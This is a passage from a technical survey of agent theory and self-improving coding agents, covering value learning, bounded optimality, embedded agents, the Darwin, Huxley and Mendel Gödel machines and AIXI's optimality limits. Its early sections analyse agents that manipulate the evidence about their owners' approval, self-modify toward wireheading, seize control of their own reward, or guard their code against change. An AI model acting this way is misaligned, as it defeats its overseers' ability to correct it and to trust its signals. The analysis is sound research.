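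The old problem returns if the robot uses a bad rule for evidence. Suppose the rule treats every button press as proof that the owner approves of what the robot is doing, and the robot can press the button itself without penalty. By pressing it while vacuuming, the robot becomes certain that vacuuming is right and scores 10, more than it would get by asking. A well-behaved rule prevents this because it lets no action change the expected probability of a candidate. Asking meets that condition, since the robot has a 0.6 chance of becoming certain about vacuuming and a 0.4 chance of ruling it out, which averages to the original 0.6. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that learn their values have a reason to steer what they learn.

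The candidate functions also need a common scale. If the mopping function counted square meters instead of rooms, at 20 square meters per room, mopping without asking would be worth 0.4 × 200 = 80, compared with 6 for vacuuming, and the choice of unit would have decided between the two before the owner said anything.

No real agent can consider every complete history, and approximating this creates another problem. Suppose a designer has the agent look 100 steps ahead. According to *value learners and wireheading*, the agent would want to modify itself to look only 99 steps ahead at the next step, then 98, and so on. This is because it currently cares only about those 100 steps, while a successor with a moving window would also care about later ones.

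Dewey presents value learning as a framework, not a full design. A designer still has to supply the candidate utility functions, a rule for judging them by evidence, and a way to predict the world. The framework shows more precisely than the reward maximizer where the problem of specifying a goal lies, but it leaves most of that problem unsolved.

### Bounded optimality

None of Dewey's formulas limits how long the agent can compute. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian had made that limit part of the definition of a good agent in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Like Dewey, they distinguish the agent function from what produces it, but they divide what produces it into a program and an architecture, the machine that runs the program.

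The same program can therefore implement different agent functions on different machines. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find the best move. On a personal computer under tournament rules, it runs out of time first, so it implements an agent function that loses on time. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible for a machine if some program running on that machine produces each action on time, and far fewer functions are feasible than computable.

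An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one its machine can run:

l∗ = arg max_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E)

L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in the environments E. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program must have the best expected result in tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

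Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program for simple tasks. One of their examples is a mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, or the machine jams. In a numerical example, an agent has three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline always falls at 8 seconds, the agent should run only the slowest procedure.

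If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, the slowest procedure meets it only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the procedures from fastest to slowest has an expected value of 0.25, because the agent usually has some answer when the deadline comes. Running only the 5-second procedure also gives 0.25. The best program therefore depends on the machine and the deadlines, not just on the quality of the final answer.

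### Agents whose code the environment can rewrite

A bounded-optimal agent has limited computing power, but nothing in its environment can take that power away or alter the program. Orseau and Ring remove this protection in two stages. They start with a version of bounded optimality in which the agent chooses its own next policy along with each action. In the first stage, which they call space embedding, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. The agent can only propose its next policy, π′, and the environment determines the actual one, π_{t+1}:

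V(π_t, h) = Σ_{a, π′} π_t(a, π′) Σ_{o, π_{t+1}} ρ(o, π_{t+1} | h, a, π′) [ γ_t u(hao) + V(π_{t+1}, hao) ]

Here ρ is the designers' probability distribution over what the environment will do, ideally a universal prior combined with everything they know about the world. The utility u is a number between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the discount weight for step t. In the workshop example, the robot always proposes to keep its cleaning program. The technicians return that program with probability 0.8 and a tool-fetching program with probability 0.2. The value of entering the workshop is the average of the two successors' values, weighted by these probabilities.

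Orseau and Ring argue that an agent in this framework can predict changes to its own code, such as an upgrade by its engineers, while AIXI and AIXItl cannot, even in principle. They also apply this criticism to the Gödel machine, which is more debatable because the Gödel machine's axioms describe its own hardware, and Schmidhuber discusses a machine that builds itself a faster computer.

If the environment can write to the agent's code, the agent can die. Ring and Orseau had already studied a survival agent in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which earns a utility of 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In some environments this agent stops exploring. If it has good reason to believe that an action will delete its code for one step, it will never try that action again, even if the action has since become harmless. They also argue, for a simple case,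 that a reinforcement learner that can set its own reward behaves exactly like the survival agent, because only losing its code can still lower its reward.

Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, consider an environment that can also rewrite the agent's record of the past. A deterministic agent can detect some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions. But this test fails if the environment lets the agent act for several steps, deletes the latest part of the record, changes the last remaining observation and lets the agent continue from there. Every recorded action is then one the agent would have taken, and the agent has no memory of the missing steps.

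In such an environment, choosing at random can be better than any deterministic rule. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment records which one it takes on the second step. From then on, the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it takes the other action. If it repeats the recorded action, it receives nothing, and the environment resets the agent's memory to its state at the second step. A deterministic agent always makes the same choice from the same memory, so it never receives the reward. An agent that flips a coin receives it about half the time. AIXI never needs to randomize because its memory is always intact.

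No agent of this kind can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For every reinforcement learner π, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that reads the agent's code and gives a reward of 0 forever if the code is π, and a reward of 1 at every step if it is not.

Hutter's example of the two doors also shows that no agent can do well in every environment, but in that example the agent loses because of its actions. An ordinary environment receives only actions, so it must give the same rewards to two programs that act alike. An environment that can read code can punish π while rewarding a copy that differs only by one unused instruction. An agent can still be the best on average under a prior that weights the environments.

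### Agents that the environment computes

An outside device still runs a space-embedded agent's code and returns the result immediately, however long the computation would take, which no physical machine could do. In the second stage, space-time embedding, Orseau and Ring remove this device, so the environment itself computes the agent. Hutter's model has separate Turing machines for the agent and the environment, whereas space-time embedding uses a single machine, and the agent is the content of one of its ordinary work tapes.

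The agent no longer needs a separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computation it gets. Actions and observations also drop out of the notation. Both are just changes to the contents of memory, so the history becomes the sequence of those contents, π₁π₂π₃ and so on. The final definition is:

π∗ = arg max_{π₁ : ℓ(π₁) ≤ l} V(π₁)

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) [ γ_t u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t) ]

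The symbols have these meanings:

- π₁ is the initial program, and ℓ(π₁) is its length in bits.
- l is the greatest length that the programmers are prepared to write. It applies only to the initial program, which may grow or shrink afterwards.
- π_t is the content of the agent's part of the environment at step t.
- ρ gives the probability of each possible next content, given all the earlier ones.
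- u is the utility of the sequence so far, and γ_t is the discount weight for step t.

AIXI's equation takes a maximum at every step until the end of the agent's life, and Dewey's formulas take one at the present step. This definition takes a single maximum, before the agent starts running. After that, everything the agent does results from the environment's computation. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that produce the initial program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices, and they add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

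They illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by fixed rules. In the Game of Life, the best-known example, each cell is either live or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbors are live. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid. The agent starts as a square of cells that the programmer can fill in freely. A small pattern inside the square is its "heart", and utility is 1 at each step while the heart keeps its shape and 0 otherwise. Gliders from outside the square can destroy the heart.

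The rules of the Game of Life are deterministic, but the programmer does not know what is in the surrounding cells, so survival is uncertain. Suppose the programmer can choose between two initial patterns, and the discount weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. One pattern sits still and has a 90% chance of surviving each step. Its value is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.9² × 0.9³ and so on, or about 4.7. The other builds a shield. Building it has a 30% chance of breaking the heart on the first step, but if the heart survives, it is safe afterwards. This pattern's value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the programmer should choose it.

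With enough cells, the best pattern might have to detect gliders, learn where they come from and move out of the way. It does not need to contain a description of the heart or the utility function, which exist only in the definition the programmers use to compare patterns. The heart may also drift away from its original cells, and over time the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may disappear. Utility can instead depend on the whole grid, for instance on the total number of live cells.

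Orseau and Ring write that the equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build artificial general intelligence. That is true only if u represents what those people want and ρ describes the real world well, and both are very hard to write down. They acknowledge that they greatly lack insight into ρ. They also concede that for specialized AI their framework may be a step backward from Russell's, because hiding the cycle of actions and observations makes an agent's behavior harder to analyze.

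A machine that rewrites itself faces much the same choice as the programmers. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that AIXI can assume its future selves will behave well. An embedded agent has to treat its future selves as part of the environment and convince itself that they will behave well. But it can use the same reasoning to compare a radical redesign with leaving its code unchanged.

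Some critics thought that a framework built on blocks of memory was too general and lost what makes something an agent. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau replied that the traditional framework is no stricter, since even a stone fits it if one ignores the inputs and keeps the output constant. He added that an intelligent program might split itself across many computers, making it hard to say which machine was the agent. To the objection that the framework is too hard to use, he answered, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world." Others, including Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), have since developed different models without the strict separation between agent and environment.

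Orseau does not think that every analysis needs an embedded agent. An agent in the traditional framework can predict that a falling anvil will crush its arms and cameras if the model counts its body as part of the environment. The framework is fairly safe if nothing can break, age or drug the part of the agent that does the computing. Software rarely meets that condition, because tampering with source code is even easier than tampering with a brain.

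## Self-improving coding agents: keeping the changes that test well

Developers of working agents can change an agent, run the new version on test tasks and see how it scores. They lack the proof that a Gödel machine needs before it changes anything, and the accurate description of the world that Orseau and Ring's definition needs.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* gives an example of why it is impractical to prove that a change will improve an agent. A test-running tool designed for one setup can confuse a coding agent in another, even though such a tool seems certain to help. The effect depends on how the agent's language model was trained, which no practical set of axioms describes.

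### Early systems that kept what worked

In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko rewrote its own rules of thumb. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eurisko's success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and removed bad rules by hand.

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, automated that judgment. The learner changes its own policy, and at certain checkpoints it calculates its average reward per step since each change. It then undoes the most recent changes until the average since each remaining change is higher than the average since the change before it.

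Suppose a learner made change A at step 1,000 and change B at step 2,000. It earned 100 units of reward before A, 225 between A and B, and 75 in the 500 steps since B. At step 2,500 its average reward per step is 0.16 over its whole life, 0.20 since A and 0.15 since B. It undoes B, because 0.15 is less than 0.20, and keeps A, because 0.20 is more than 0.16.

The learner can't start over and compare how it does with and without a change, so it can't tell whether the change caused a drop in rewards. If rewards became scarcer after step 2,000 for some other reason, the learner would still attribute the drop to B. Coding agents largely avoid this problem because researchers can reset the test environment and give every version the same tasks.

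Ren and colleagues point out that older systems had to search through low-level code or the raw weights of a neural network. A language model can instead propose the kind of change a programmer would make.

A modern coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that includes its instructions, memory, tools and the logic that decides what happens next. Ren and colleagues divide self-improving agents by which part changes. Retraining the model is slower, but it consolidates gains across many tasks. Changing the scaffold is faster and easier to reverse, and all the coding agents described here improve themselves this way.

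*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) names Gödel Agent as the first self-modifying agent of this kind built on a language model. Gödel Agent both solves tasks and rewrites itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) followed in 2025. It edits its entire Python codebase, and the best version so far makes each new change.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI released the Darwin Gödel Machine in May 2025. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains a single, deliberately simple one. This agent can run commands and edit files, but it can only view or replace a whole file at a time. Each round has these steps:

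1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code. The result is a child agent.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest candidates on the harder benchmark get another 140.
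5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent that solves a fraction s of its tasks and already has n working children gets this weight in the first step:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of about 0.27, so the system is 2.7 times as likely to pick it. Every agent without a perfect score has some chance of being picked.

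The design relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at reprogramming itself. This is plausible because both involve coding. *Darwin Gödel Machine* criticizes earlier systems, including Gödel Agent, for using tasks that don't always require the skills needed for self-modification.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

The developers tested the agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and solving them often requires edits to several files. Polyglot has shorter exercises in six programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the starting agent, and 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, up from 14.2%.

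The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the improvements would look familiar to a programmer. The agents learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage, to try a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt, and to consider earlier attempts when making new ones.

The developers also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores here are for a 50-task subset:

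| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive matters because, without it, one bad change handicaps every later agent. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a system that built only on its top scorer would probably have abandoned that line.

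The case for self-improvement is weaker. When the starting agent made every change, the score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the gain didn't depend on improving the agent that made the changes. Improved agents do seem to make better changes, since the full system gained 11 more points and 51% of its children could still edit code, compared with 33% in the other run. But the full run also cost more than twice as much, which weakens the comparison.

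The developers tested whether the improvements were specific to one model by changing the language model and keeping the scaffold the same. The best SWE-bench agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, raised each Claude model's score by just over one percentage point.

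Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. An agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on tasks in all the languages.

The machine never changes its language model's weights, and its agents cannot alter the rules for choosing parents, testing children or maintaining the archive. In principle an agent could rewrite the code that trains its language model, but the developers left this for future work because of the computing power it would require.

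### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine favors parents with high scores, but an agent that codes well may still be bad at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2025) propose judging an agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

The Huxley machine adds up the test results of an agent's whole clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 60, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 42 of 60. A's own score is higher, at 60% against 40%. But A's clade has passed 32 of 80 tests (40%) and B's has passed 50 of 80 (62.5%), so the machine is more likely to choose B as the next parent.

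The choice is partly random, because a clade with few tests may have done well by luck. For each clade, the machine draws a random number from the range of success rates that fit the clade's results, then picks the clade with the highest number. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so the machine sometimes picks it even if its results so far are worse.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent early and spend the remaining tests on a more promising one. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each child a fixed batch of tasks, even if the child fails the first nine. The Huxley machine creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which gives it about 55 agents after 800 tests.

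To check the idea, Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between each system's scores for its agents and the best result among each agent's descendants, where 1 is a perfect match. They excluded results that would have revealed the answer. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the Huxley machine, 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin machine. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. With equal weights, the Huxley machine's lead was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin machine.

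With a budget of 800 tests and the same starting agent, the three systems achieved these results:

| System | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The saving in computing time is large, although some of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel. The SWE-bench scores of 56.7% and 53.3% differ by only two tasks out of 60 (34 versus 32).

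A longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, raised a stronger starting agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from another version that the run had not used. With the same language model, the evolved scaffold solved 40.1%, up from 34.8% for its ancestor and about level with SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, at 39.6%.

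Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine if it knew how well the best agent in each clade would eventually perform. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's performance counts, that tests are repeatable, that each modification uses one unit of budget and that proofs use none. Schmidhuber's machine has a single life, and every cycle of proof search uses up some of its time, so the theorem covers a much easier problem. The real Huxley machine can also only estimate each clade's future performance, so the theorem does not guarantee that it chooses well.

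### Giving the agent better evidence

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, released August 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents but changes the information an agent gets before it edits itself. In the earlier machines, each change responds to one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel machine uses the archive to compare the same agent's attempts at different tasks and different agents' attempts at the same task.

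Comparing two of an agent's failures can reveal a common cause. Suppose each failed task depends on five parts of the scaffold, and only one part is involved in both. If the failures have the same cause, it must be that part, whereas one failure alone would leave five possible causes. When an agent fails a task that another agent has solved, the successful attempt shows what to do differently. The failing agent has to work out what helped and build its own version rather than copy the other agent's code.

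Liu and colleagues gave the Huxley and Mendel machines the same starting agent, the same language model and 200 tests each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley machine raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3% and the Mendel machine raised it to 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. The gap was wider on a Polyglot subset, where the Huxley machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel machine raised it to 93.2%.

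The Polyglot agents also performed differently on SWE-bench Pro, an unfamiliar benchmark with larger and harder projects. The starting agent scored 16.7%, the Huxley agent 13.3% and the Mendel agent 26.7%. The Huxley agent's score suggests that its gains on Polyglot were partly specific to that benchmark.

Removing either comparison reduced the Polyglot result, to 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between agents. The second figure is below the Huxley machine's 77.9%, even though that machine makes no comparisons. Chance may therefore account for several points in these experiments, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs they could report.

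With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model from 2026, the starting agent solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench tasks. The Darwin machine's best agent had reached 50.0% a year earlier, after two weeks of self-modification. The task sets and scaffolds differed, but the newer language model probably made more difference than all the changes to the older scaffold.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

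In the Darwin machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into an instruction for the next change, and the agents cannot edit it. The procedure is also specific to coding. If the task were writing poetry, an agent could become a better poet without getting better at changing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by putting two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent changes the program, including its own code. The system still uses an archive and chooses parents much as the Darwin machine does.

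Zhang and colleagues tried the system on two jobs at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. During development the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test the reward had to make it raise its body as high as possible. These are the median scores over five runs on tasks held back for the final test:

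| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin machine that people adapted to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review exaggerates the improvement. The starting agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the early gain came from learning the right one. The comparison with the adapted Darwin machine is more useful: hyperagents did at least as well without anyone tailoring them to the tasks, although the differences were not statistically significant. In the robot test, hyperagents usually found rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted Darwin machine often found only rewards that made it stand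 tall.

The hyperagents also developed ways to manage their own improvement, writing code that tracked scores across generations and keeping notes for later versions. In one note, they described generation 55 as the most accurate reviewer but too harsh and generation 64 as better balanced, and proposed combining their strengths. In another, they recorded that a later correction had gone too far, producing a reviewer that accepted 94% of papers.

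To test whether these skills were general, Zhang and colleagues moved the evolved programs to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and let it produce 50 new versions of the task agent. Meta agents from the earlier jobs raised the grading score from 0 to 0.630, while the original meta agent did not improve it in the median run. Moving only the meta agent worked almost as well, at 0.620, whereas moving only the task agent gave 0.100. This is the best evidence so far that such a system can learn a general skill of improving agents.

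The advantage shrank when the meta agents could also change. Earlier experience helped at first, but after 200 rounds the programs that began with it reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Hyperagents were no better than the Darwin machine at coding. Their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The language models, tasks and tests stay fixed, and so does the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

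In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to programs that learn how to solve optimization problems. Their hyper agent rewrites its own instructions and those of a task agent, which then edits the optimization program. Each test involves training a small neural network, so the agents can redesign a learning algorithm, but they cannot retrain the language model that runs them. Starting from a simple program, the system produced optimizers that beat recent human designs on three kinds of problems.

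### AI research at whole laboratories

AI companies retrain their language models, increasingly with the help of AI. This makes a laboratory a larger self-improving system, although people still choose most of the changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

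When AI speeds up coding, overall progress speeds up by less, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes 40 of the 100 days needed to develop a model, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The coding then takes 5 days, and the whole project takes 65. Much of the other 60 days can go to waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next.

In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent capability gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker condition than AI doing this work alone.

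The article also links this help to a faster release schedule. A faster schedule is weak evidence that AI has sped up research, because a laboratory can also release models more often by using more computing power or accepting smaller advances. Measuring the effect would require estimating how fast the laboratory would have progressed without AI's help.

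## Does AIXI's optimality hold, and does it help to build agents?

In 2000 Hutter expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but he had no proof. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) removed most of the support for that expectation. It showed that a bad choice of the universal machine that determines AIXI's prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however poor.

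AIXI can still help engineers despite its flaws. Researchers have built small agents from its formula, and other theorems concern what a very general agent must contain.

### Why prediction is safer than action

Solomonoff's predictor also depends on a universal machine, but a bad choice of machine does only limited harm to its predictions. Suppose machine A can simulate machine B using a 1,000-bit interpreter. A sequence with a 100-bit program on B then has a program of at most 1,100 bits on A. Switching from B to A raises the limit on the predictor's serious mistakes from 100 to 1,100, however long the sequence is.

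A predictor receives the correct next bit whatever it guessed, so each mistake improves its later guesses, but an agent may never correct a false belief about an action it doesn't try.

### The indifference prior and the dogmatic prior

Suppose an agent will live for m steps and can only go left or right. Leike and Hutter design a machine on which every program starts with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps left and right before the environment program receives the action. Every combination of these bits has the same weight, so the agent expects the same consequences from either action. All policies are equally good under this indifference prior, so AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. The machine is contrived, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent lives longer than m steps.

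The dogmatic prior is more troubling because it can make AIXI follow any computable policy. In the earlier example, AIXI could always press the button for a sure reward of 0.5 instead of pulling the lever that probably gives 1. To produce this behavior, Leike and Hutter add one environment to AIXI's usual mixture. This environment produces the same percepts as the mixture as long as the agent presses the button. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever.

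A number ε determines how much weight the original mixture keeps. If ε = 0.1, the new environment has ten times as much weight as the mixture, so their probabilities are 10/11 and 1/11. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's options are worth:

- Pressing the button: 10/11 × 0.5 + 1/11 × 0.5 = 0.5
- Pulling the lever: at most 10/11 × 0 + 1/11 × 1, or about 0.09

The agent presses the button, which teaches it nothing about the lever. The new environment and the mixture predict the same percepts as long as the agent keeps pressing, so Bayes's rule leaves their probabilities at 10/11 and 1/11. In general, AIXI follows the chosen policy as long as the policy's value under the original mixture exceeds ε, so it has a reason to deviate only when it expects almost no reward from continuing.

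A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform worse than chance. If an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, the prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing gets half right. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because a threat about later rewards has no effect on it.

It is hard to say what makes a machine natural, so the objection that nobody would choose such a machine is hard to support, even though Leike and Hutter themselves call both examples unnatural. A designer could require that the machine and an ordinary one can each imitate the other using a short interpreter. The dogmatic machine comes close to passing this test. With ε = 0.1, it needs only 4 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and the interpreter in the other direction is short if the policy is simple. The test also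 doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by working out how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

### What remains of the older optimality results

AIXI is Pareto optimal under any universal prior, but Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is too. Suppose one policy makes a robot walk into a wall forever, and a rival policy makes it dock at the charger. After some history, the two policies choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the robot walks into the wall and 0 forever if it does anything else. The docking policy does worse in that environment, so it is not at least as good in every environment, which it would have to be to Pareto dominate the wall policy. The same construction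 works for any policy and any rival.

Legg-Hutter intelligence also depends on the machine, and AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if the agent and the test use the same machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. A test can give 99% of its weight to an environment in which going left first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. With a suitable choice of machine, an agent that does nothing earns almost the highest possible score.

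Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, but allow that it may still serve as a gold standard. They show that the existing theorems cannot guarantee that AIXI performs well with an ordinary machine, but they do not show that it performs badly with one.

### When AIXI stops exploring

In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments, a result that does not depend on an unlucky prior. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a class if, in every environment in that class, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available to it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the proof.

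Suppose a robot earns 0.5 at every step if it stays at its charger. It can also explore a corridor, where it earns nothing until it gets back. The walk takes longer the later it sets out. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot that leaves at step 100 walks for 44 steps, so discounting makes the trip worth almost nothing.

If the robot explored forever, it would keep choosing trips worth less and less. But its predictions about its own actions become accurate, and it never loses all confidence in the true environment, in which staying put is worth 0.5. So at some point it stops exploring for good. Another environment could behave identically up to that point, after which the corridor gives a reward of 1 at every step. There, the robot would still stay at its charger and miss half the available reward forever. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

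Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that the problem extends beyond Bayesian agents. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, and no deterministic policy meets this standard. An agent has to keep exploring, for a whole effective horizon at a time, in case something has changed, and it loses reward each time nothing has. Kim and Lee add that no deterministic policy can even guarantee an eventual gap of less than 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

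Hutter's positive result for Bayesian agents that consider only ergodic, finite Markov decision processes still holds if the effective horizon keeps growing. But with a fixed discount factor, such as 0.9, a dogmatic prior can trap these agents too.

### Ways to keep exploring

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that adding a good exploration method to AIXI reduces the problem. BayesExp, which Lattimore proposed in 2013, acts like AIXI until it expects that it could learn more than a set amount, then spends an effective horizon gathering information. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random, weighted by the agent's current probabilities, and acts optimally for that environment for an effective horizon before picking again. A knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward and chooses actions only for the information they provide.

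| Agent | Guarantee | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BayesExp | The gap to the best value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero | The effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | The expected gap shrinks to zero | Serious mistakes can continue forever, though they become rarer |
| Knowledge-seeking agent | Predictions become accurate even for actions the agent does not take | There is no guarantee about reward |

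Thompson sampling can escape the dogmatic prior in the lever example. The original mixture has probability 1/11, and within it the lever works with probability 0.8, so the agent picks an environment with a working lever about 7% of the time. It then pulls the lever, and if the lever works, the reward disproves the environment in which pulling it gives a reward of 0 forever.

This extra exploration loses reward at first. Suppose there are 101 levers, and the first always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the other 100 gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent pulls the first lever forever and gives up 0.01 each time. Thompson sampling tries about 50 worthless levers before it finds the best one. If it picks a new environment after every pull, it needs about 5,000 pulls to catch up with the Bayesian agent.

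### Exploration where mistakes are permanent

An asymptotically optimal agent has to try every option, because any of them might lead to a large reward. If one of the options leads to a trap, the agent eventually falls into it. After that, all its actions are equally worthless, so it counts as acting optimally. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* credits Toby Ord with the observation that an agent in such a world either ends up in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

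The guarantees are more useful if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Then, with a suitable discount, if the agent's expected gap shrinks to zero, so does its average loss per step. But these results concern only the limit, so an agent can satisfy them and still perform badly for its first billion steps.

If the prior is reasonable and some mistakes are permanent, AIXI's reluctance to explore may be wiser than trying every option. Leike leaves open what a good optimality criterion for general reinforcement learning would be.

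### How uncomputable AIXI is

The halting problem is limit-computable, meaning that a program's output can change but eventually settles on the right answer. The program can output "never halts" while it runs the program being tested, and switch to "halts" if that program stops.

Hutter described AIXI with a finite lifetime as limit-computable, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* finds that this does not hold in general, because when two actions are equally good, improving estimates of their values can keep changing which one looks best indefinitely. The thesis shows that exact AIXI would be limit-computable for a machine that could also look up whether any given program halts. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable without such help, though still not computable.

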